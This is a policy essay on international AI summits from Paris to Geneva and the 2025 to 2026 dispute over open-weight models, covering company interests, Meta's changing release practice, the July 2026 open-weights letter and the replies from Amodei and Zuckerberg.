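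The size of the Paris summit may explain part of the loss. Bletchley was limited to 100 people representing about 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which made agreement harder. But size cannot explain why there was no session on the Seoul commitments, since the programme had room for about 100 side events worldwide.

The Paris summit gave more attention to openness and less to safety, but one change did not necessarily cause the other. The organisers could have praised open models and still asked the Seoul signatories to report on their frameworks. The turn towards investment and adoption also suited closed companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Axios that the mood seemed very different from the earlier summits, and that people were excited and thought "maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe".

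### Critics and defenders of the Paris summit

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement that Axios quoted, he wanted the next one to focus on AI's risks, the economic changes ahead and keeping democracies in the lead. Bengio also complained that the summit had missed its chance to take major, approaching risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute, headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, urged countries not to sign the summit's statement because it was vague and unambitious.

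Campos and Touzet called the summit a setback for managing AI's risks worldwide. They suggested that future summits run two tracks, one continuing Bletchley's work on frontier AI and the other developing public-interest uses with a wider group. If that failed, governments could create a separate forum. They cited the 1950s international conferences on peaceful nuclear technology, where experts who met to discuss its benefits also began working together on its dangers.

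The critics wanted governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities, whoever developed them, and none of these criticisms was an objection to open models. Amodei had a commercial interest in how governments treated his open competitors, but he complained about a lack of urgency, and Bengio, an academic, made nearly the same complaint.

Mozilla was much more positive. Baker wrote that people increasingly recognised openness as essential to AI safety, and she called the summit one of the most positive and proactive international meetings on AI so far. Rebecca Finlay, who runs Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official results showed no tangible progress.

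These replies only partly answer the critics. More support for open tools is useful for everyday safety work, and a summit can start valuable conversations without producing a strong text. But Baker does not explain here what governments should do about a model that is too dangerous to release, or why they should not have asked companies about their promises. Creative Commons, which shares Mozilla's commitment to openness, was more cautious. It complained that politicians treated regulation and innovation as opposites, and expected to judge the summit by what governments did afterwards.

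### Vance's argument about incumbents

On the second day, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He argued that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and promised not to "snuff out the startups and the grad students". He said American law would treat "big tech, little tech" and everyone else equally. The Daily Signal summarised these remarks as a warning that incumbents use regulation to shut out competition.

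The warning resembled LeCun's earlier accusation of regulatory capture and the concern about concentrated power in Mozilla's joint statement. Vance's example of European privacy law shows how regulation can favour incumbents. A small company faces what he called "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of a large fine, so some firms block European users. A large company can spread the same legal costs over many more customers.

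Vance and the open-source advocates wanted different things, however. He promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and that American technology would remain the world's "gold standard". LeCun, by contrast, had feared a future in which a few American and Chinese companies controlled everyone's AI. Vance also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, several of which are incumbents that start-ups in other countries compete with.

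Mozilla's letter had called for regulators to have better tools for monitoring large AI systems, and had presented openness as a way to make AI safer. Vance set the subject of safety aside and wanted a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's discussions. His principle of equal treatment gave no special support to open weights, since a start-up with a closed model would also benefit from lighter rules. His government then refused to sign a statement in which other countries promised to avoid market concentration, although that promise does not appear to have been the reason.

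### The Delhi declaration

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The official *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, contains one sentence about open source, which states that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", can help people scale, copy and adapt AI systems across sectors.

The sentence is weaker than the Paris wording, mainly because it refers to applications rather than models. An application is the program people use, and its code can be public even if it sends every request to a closed model on a company's servers. A free medical app built on GPT-5 could fit the description. "Other accessible approaches" could also include cheap subscriptions to closed services.

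| | Paris, February 2025 | Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the signatories support | "Open AI models", and AI that is "open" | "Open-source AI applications", "where appropriate" |
| Where the support appears | The opening paragraph and the priorities | The section on economic growth and social good |
| Uses of the word "safety" | Four | None |
| Earlier company commitments | The signatories "note" them | No mention |
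| United States, United Kingdom and China | Only China signed | All three endorsed the text |

The Delhi declaration never mentions safety, whereas the Paris statement does, although some reporters claimed otherwise. The declaration's section on "Secure and Trusted AI" refers to security, industry's voluntary measures and technical solutions. It also recognises the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and tests that anyone can use and adapt. The Commons resembles ROOST, so the idea of open tools for safer AI carried over from Paris to Delhi. Another section takes note of a charter on access to "foundational AI resources", without specifying whether these include model weights.

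Modi had called for open-source AI at the Paris summit, so the weak wording is unlikely to reflect opposition from the host. The text is cautious on almost every subject and describes nearly all its initiatives as voluntary, which probably made it easier for 87 countries, the European Union and one UN agency to endorse it.

EU officials had circulated a revised draft of the declaration on 10 February (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the declaration was expected on a Friday but appeared late on Saturday. The final text differs from the draft only in small corrections and the list of endorsers, and its sentence about open source is identical. As in Paris, open-source advocates did not change the official wording on openness during the summit.

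### What companies promised in Delhi

A group of companies also made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which consist of two voluntary pledges. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) describes them as follows:

- *Usage.* Companies will study how people use AI across the economy and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit.
- *Languages and contexts.* Companies will improve the ways they test AI systems in different languages, cultures and practical uses.

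India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the Delhi commitments on stage. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he mentions no risk threshold and no circumstances in which a company would withhold a model. The Seoul commitments had at least required companies to choose thresholds for intolerable risk, and the Delhi commitments did not repeat or cancel that requirement.

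The Asia Group names 11 signatories. Of the international signatories, Meta and Cohere are the most associated with open weights, and Cohere's research arm launched open-weight models covering more than 70 languages at the summit. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also published the weights of some models by then. The Indian signatories were Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

The Asia Group's list of signatories includes neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer, though it may be incomplete because it introduces the names with "including". Vaishnaw called the companies' leaders to the stage by their first names, and the transcript doesn't show him calling Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Mistral therefore probably did not sign, although Mensch gave a keynote speech at the summit. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose models were among the strongest that anyone could download, also seem not to have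 signed.

### Usage data from models that other people run

The pledge on usage fits closed developers better than open ones. A company that runs a chatbot can use software to sort conversations by subject and publish the totals. A developer has no such records for copies of its model that people run themselves. It may know the number of downloads, but one copy might serve a whole hospital while another sits unused on a laptop.

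As an invented example, suppose a company offers a model through its own service and also publishes the weights.

| | Conversations per day | Medical conversations | Medical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own service | 900,000 | 45,000 | 5% |
| Copies that others run | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60% |
| All use of the model | 1,000,000 | 105,000 | 10.5% |

The company can measure only the first row. If it reported that 5 per cent of use was medical, it would be correct about its own service but would understate the model's real medical use by more than half. Such errors are likely because organisations with sensitive data have a particular reason to run models on their own machines.

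The company could still keep its promise. Kumar (2026) writes in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* that companies can publish the statistics themselves or share them through international collaborations, and he mentions no requirement to cover every model. Meta could use data from its own AI assistant. A developer with no service of its own could survey users or ask the firms that host its model for totals. It could also release the model with software that reports back, but users could remove that software, and the reporting would undermine the privacy that led some of them to choose a downloadable model.

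The gap matters because the Indian government wanted the data to inform policy on jobs and skills. If more people switch to models they run themselves, the companies' figures will cover less of the economy.

Open weights are more helpful for the pledge on languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the pledge but fear that it could become a box-checking exercise. They note that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of tests, and that translated tests can miss what local users need to know. A health test written for the West might barely cover tuberculosis, which is common in India. They want independent researchers to do more of the testing, and object that companies' access schemes let them choose their own evaluators. Publishing a model's weights makes independent testing easier, because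 researchers can then test it in Tagalog or Tamil without applying for access.

### Sovereignty in Delhi

By the Delhi summit, defenders of openness were talking less about safety and more about dependence on foreign companies. In his keynote, Mensch argued that every government, hospital and public institution needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button" for its AI. Scientists at Bletchley had wanted off switches that nobody could remove, whereas Mensch was worried about who controlled the switch. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, which protects a hospital that has a copy but is dangerous when a criminal has one.

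Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, told Nolan that he saw "real hunger" at the summit for AI that was open-source, sovereign and culturally tailored. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, also spoke of sovereignty, but he meant that countries should build their own capabilities on American technology instead of waiting to become self-sufficient. He rejected centralised global oversight. An American open-weight model could satisfy both men to some extent, because the customer would hold the weights and the technology would still be American.

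Reactions to the pledges resembled those in Paris. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that companies had made any commitments, and hoped that binding international agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not reflect those discussions.

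### The next summit

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets two priorities: AI that brings prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Safety is therefore back in the host's stated aims, though only as one of three adjectives describing the use of AI, and neither priority mentions open models.

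Swiss officials have shown some interest in openness elsewhere. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports on a session about widening access to AI through international collaboration and open-source development. State Secretary Bernard Maissen opened the session and spoke about Switzerland's plans to host the summit. Switzerland was also one of Current AI's first country partners.

Outside groups want more than the summits have agreed. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), which reports on consultations about the summit, lists open models among the features of the trusted and sovereign digital infrastructure that participants asked for. Participants were also frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation, and some proposed that Switzerland offer "proof of implementation". The Delhi signatories' findings on usage are due by then, so the Swiss hosts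 could use them to show implementation, an opportunity the French organisers passed up with the Seoul frameworks.

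## Who defended open weights, and how their interests changed

By the summer of 2026, the companies defending open weights included Google and OpenAI, which sold their best models only as a service. By October, Meta, the largest defender in 2023, was keeping its strongest model private. Commercial interests explain much of these changes. A company can profit from a true claim as easily as from a false one, so its interests don't show whether its argument is right, but they help predict what it will do once openness starts to cost it money.

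### What each party gains

Meta makes its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a public letter in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also expected competition to stay fierce, and reasoned in a passage quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* that opening any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best. Llama also gave Meta influence over how others built AI products.

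That explanation fits Meta less well now. Since July 2026 the company has sold outside programmers access to its Muse models, and in his August essay Zuckerberg promised an auction where people can buy extra computing power for their AI assistants. The licence for Muse Spark Open requires large companies to make a separate agreement. Meta can now lose revenue by publishing a model, although it still earns far more from advertising.

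Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs a model. The closed developers are huge customers, but some of them, including Google, design their own chips. A bank or hospital that runs a downloaded model also needs hardware, so open weights give Nvidia more buyers and make it less dependent on a few large ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives different reasons. He wrote in a post reported by Fortune (2026) that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty".

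Cloud companies are in a similar position. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Muse Spark Open on their platforms, and they can charge for computing time no matter who trained the model. Google can therefore support open weights without intending to publish Gemini's.

Hugging Face hosts public models for free and sells computing power and business accounts, so each important open release brings it potential customers, which a model kept on Anthropic's servers does not. Mistral sells access to its models and helps organisations run them on their own machines. Its European customers are also paying for independence from American suppliers, and keeping the weights in their own data centres is the most convincing form of that independence.

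Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative have much less money at stake and campaign mainly on principle. Both still receive industry money, as most of Mozilla's income comes from Google's payments for search traffic and the Initiative accepts corporate sponsors. But neither depends on selling a model, so they are freer than Meta's business partners to criticise Meta.

Some of Meta's opponents also accept its argument about concentrated power. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has worked to destroy what it calls Meta's "surveillance capitalist" business, said that it "unfortunately" had to agree with Zuckerberg about open source. The group wants to stop oligarchs from controlling AI, and presumably considers Zuckerberg one of them. Its support is better evidence for the argument than Meta's, because the group gains nothing if Meta's models spread.

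### The dispute over the word "open"

These allies disagree about what they are defending. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which requires developers to let people use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Developers must also release the weights and the code used to train and run the model. They don't have to release the training data, but they must give enough information about it for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This compromise disappointed some veterans of open-source software, who thought nobody could properly study a model without its data.

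Llama failed the definition partly because of its licence. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists terms that the Initiative could not accept: Meta barred people from using the model for critical infrastructure or regulated drugs, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. The Initiative does not consider a licence open source if it lets the developer choose among users and purposes, however sensible the choices are. This rules out even bans on dangerous uses, which may look like safety measures.

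At the Paris summit in February 2025, supporters of a rival standard launched the Open Weights Definition. Most developers publish weights but keep their data private, and a separate standard for weights lets them describe a release accurately without claiming the older and more prestigious label. From the Initiative's point of view, the drawback is that this standard could make partial disclosure respectable and reduce the pressure to disclose more.

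The dispute matters for safety because the claim that outside scrutiny makes models safer depends on what outsiders can inspect. If a developer announces that it filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, researchers with the weights can test whether the model answers dangerous questions and how easily retraining restores the knowledge. But they need information about the data to tell what the filter missed or to repeat the work with a better one. Advocates who rely on scrutiny therefore have reason to want more than weights, while those who mainly want customers to be free of their supplier may be satisfied with the weights and a permissive licence.

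The label also has legal value in Europe because of the AI Act's exemption for open-source models. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) presents Muse Spark Open as fitting that exemption, but the model's licence makes this doubtful. Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model with 30 billion weights, is a better candidate because the company released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

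### How Meta became more cautious

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that open source would be safer than the alternatives because governments and institutions with more computing power could check malicious people with less. But in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

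When Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the company hoped to open later versions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, later told Bloomberg that early training had "triggered some high risk areas", particularly in biology (quoted in telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*). He said other laboratories had the same problem. Meta had mocked such fears in 2023, but Wang's statement supports the critics' premise about growing capabilities.

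Meta turned back towards openness on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg published his essay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that the company also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, after the stronger, closed Muse Wonder, so its current practice is to open good models once it has more capable ones.

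It is hard to tell whether safety or commerce matters more to that practice, because a company worried about biological weapons would hold back its strongest model, and so would a company that wanted to sell access to it. According to Kitson, Meta has published no performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders cannot judge the danger. Commerce will look like the main reason if Meta releases Muse Wonder's weights as soon as a rival overtakes it, but the safety explanation will be more convincing if Meta waits for safeguards that survive retraining.

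### OpenAI, Mistral and LeCun

OpenAI moved in the other direction, but not far. In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority. In July he postponed the planned open-weight release for more safety tests, saying that weights cannot be pulled back once released. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and launched its stronger, closed GPT-5 two days later.

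The timing suggests, but does not prove, that competition from R1 influenced Altman. He justified the delay with the critics' main point at Bletchley. Once OpenAI had a model of its own to release, it accepted both the case for openness and the need for special caution.

Mistral built its reputation on open weights, but in February 2024 it offered its first Mistral Large only as a service. It published the next version's weights for research use, kept those of Mistral Medium 3 private in May 2025, and released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache licence that December. By October 2026 it had released Large 4, which has a trillion weights. Kitson describes it as a challenge to Chinese dominance among open models. Mistral has become more open with its top models, while Meta has become less open with its own. One likely reason for Mistral's change is that a closed model is hard to sell when customers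 can download a Chinese one of similar quality.

Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a start-up that develops "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. He still favours open research and argues that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. Shortly before the announcement, Anthropic had reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. LeCun told an alarmed American senator that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him, using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

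LeCun has held these views through a change of employer and while Meta grew more cautious, so they probably never depended much on Meta's interests. But his reply to the senator made a claim about Anthropic's motives and did not address what the hackers had done. The case complicated both sides' arguments, since the hackers had misused Claude even though it was closed, but Anthropic could detect the campaign and ban their accounts.

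### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned these scattered positions into a public dispute, because the Chinese model performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the price. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research. Companies had reason to take this seriously, since officials had already intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

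Twenty-five companies and groups, including Nvidia, Meta and Palantir, signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three largest companies that had not signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. The day before the letter, Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban (Fortune, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

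The signatories asked American policymakers to do four things:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models that would stifle competition or drive innovation abroad;
- leave distillation legal, and deal with unlawful copying through narrower measures.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark, which is uncontroversial because Meta owns both. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

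Neither Anthropic nor the Open Source Initiative is on the list. The Initiative may simply not have joined, but the text would have suited it poorly because the signatories ask for nothing about training data or licence terms. A coalition that ranged from Mozilla to Palantir would have struggled to agree on more.

### Amodei's answer

Three days later, Dario Amodei replied in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that his company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, help competition and give customers more control.

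His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might go secretly to an army. He also feared cyber and biological attacks, and thought open models might pose a greater risk of these than closed ones. But he thought banning American businesses from using open models would not help, since attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

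Amodei proposed stopping sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

Critics, among them the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. A ban would have protected the company most directly, but Amodei rejected one while admitting that it would have helped Anthropic. The accusation is more plausible for his other proposals. Limits on distillation would protect Anthropic's models from imitators. Mandatory testing also costs a large company relatively little, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder. The exemption for weaker models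 reduces this problem, but not for a small company that trains a very capable one.

The other side's interests are just as clear. Nvidia would lose sales under tighter chip controls, and companies that trail the leaders benefit most from being free to distil the leaders' models. Everyone with a proposal in this dispute would gain if it were adopted, so their motives are no reason to prefer one side.

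Amodei and the signatories disagreed mainly about evidence. The signatories argued that open models help defenders and make safeguards easier to develop. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while even a crash vaccine programme takes years to protect a population. He wanted tests before release to settle the question. The signatories also favoured testing, but they wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that phrase covers only harm that has already happened, the protections would come too late, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. If it also covers dangerous results in laboratory tests, the two positions are close.

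### Zuckerberg's reply

Zuckerberg set out the rival view in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 July, the day after Amodei's post, and at greater length in his August essay. He did not name Anthropic, but he wrote that most other laboratories were building AI for companies and governments and would shift power towards institutions if they led. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, took this as a possible reference to OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg said he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others raised, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

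He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win unjustly in court, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. Likewise, a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people could harden every system. He added that defenders would have more computing power than criminals and could get more out of the same models.

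The analogy works best where attack and defence use the same skills and repairs spread quickly. The attacks built from Firefox's published fixes showed that even cybersecurity may not meet these conditions. The analogy works poorly for biology, where people still have to be vaccinated however much computing power defenders have. Zuckerberg asked for humility on this subject because there are few precedents. He observed that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. That record is reassuring about motives, but it comes from a period when such work required scarce expertise.

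He did propose that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models to use and review during training, help it secure critical infrastructure, and work with police to identify abusers. Early access would let officials find problems before release without adding much delay. Unlike Amodei's mandatory tests, these precautions do not specify any finding that would stop a company from publishing the weights.

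Zuckerberg also moves between two meanings of distribution, publishing weights and giving people access to a model. Meta can give billions of people a powerful assistant through its apps without publishing any weights, but it could still change the assistant, raise its price or switch it off. The argument about the balance of power supports open weights much better than it supports free accounts with Meta, which are all that Muse Wonder's users have.

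### What changed in the arguments after 2023

The letter of 2026 shares its central claims with Mozilla's joint statement, but it has a different purpose and a different set of opponents.

| Subject | Joint statement, October 2023 | Letter, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Open models carry risks, as proprietary technology does | Open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them |
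| Scrutiny | Public access makes technology safer | The same, and defenders need models comparable to the attackers' |
| Concentrated power | Hasty regulation could increase it | Closed models lock in customers and create single points of failure |
| What governments should do | Gain better tools for monitoring large AI systems, among other things | Fund computing and shared resources, and avoid premature restrictions |
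| National leadership | Not an argument | The main argument |
| Distillation | Not mentioned | A legitimate technique that needs protection |

The admission that open weights carry their own risk is a real concession. Meta also no longer makes Clegg's argument that AI was too weak to be dangerous. Zuckerberg now expects superintelligence and argues that AI should be distributed because of its power.

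The biggest new factor is competition with China. Open-weight advocates had offered open models as a remedy for the power of a few American companies, but by 2026 those models came largely from Chinese developers. The letter never mentions China, but Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, presented it as a warning against driving users to Chinese systems. Zuckerberg explicitly opposed restricting foreign open models. He wanted American ones to be the best in the world, which he said required removing obstacles such as limits on distillation.

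This is a good argument against the United States restricting only its own developers. Users would switch to Chinese models that are just as hard to recall, and American companies would lose the market without making anyone safer. As a general argument for release, it has the same weakness as the marginal-risk argument, since each country can point to the other's latest model to justify releasing its own. An open model also strengthens both sides of the rivalry. According to Kitson, Wang expects Chinese developers to build on Muse Spark Open and welcomes this because he wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States.

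### Summit pledges and Chinese developers

DeepSeek and Moonshot never signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments do not cover Kimi K3 or its successor. A stricter pledge among the existing signatories would mostly bind companies whose open models are less capable than the best from DeepSeek and Moonshot. It could also increase the share of users who rely on developers that have made no commitments.

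Countries could try to use their markets instead. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, to pass safety tests before companies can sell or deploy them in the United States. That would give Moonshot a commercial reason to cooperate, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights. Amodei made the same point about a ban and concluded that testing would have to be global and include China. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons was possible because China would be a target too. The summits are one of the few places to attempt that cooperation, since China endorsed the texts in Paris and Delhi.

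A modest pledge based on Moonshot's own practice might attract Chinese signatures. Moonshot offered both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as online services before it published their weights, which left time for outside tests. Companies could promise to do this with every highly capable model, allow a fixed period for outside tests, and publish the weights only if the results stay below an agreed threshold. Waiting would cost them little, because they earn money from the service in the meantime. The threshold would be much harder to negotiate, since it could prevent a company from publishing a model's weights.

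Such a pledge would also need to specify levels of danger, since one limited to "frontier" models could exempt most Chinese releases. Hosting sites could also promise to wait for the test results before listing a model. A promise from Hugging Face, for example, would affect developers whether or not they had signed the Seoul commitments. A company could still publish its weights elsewhere, but it would lose much of the audience that makes an open release worthwhile.
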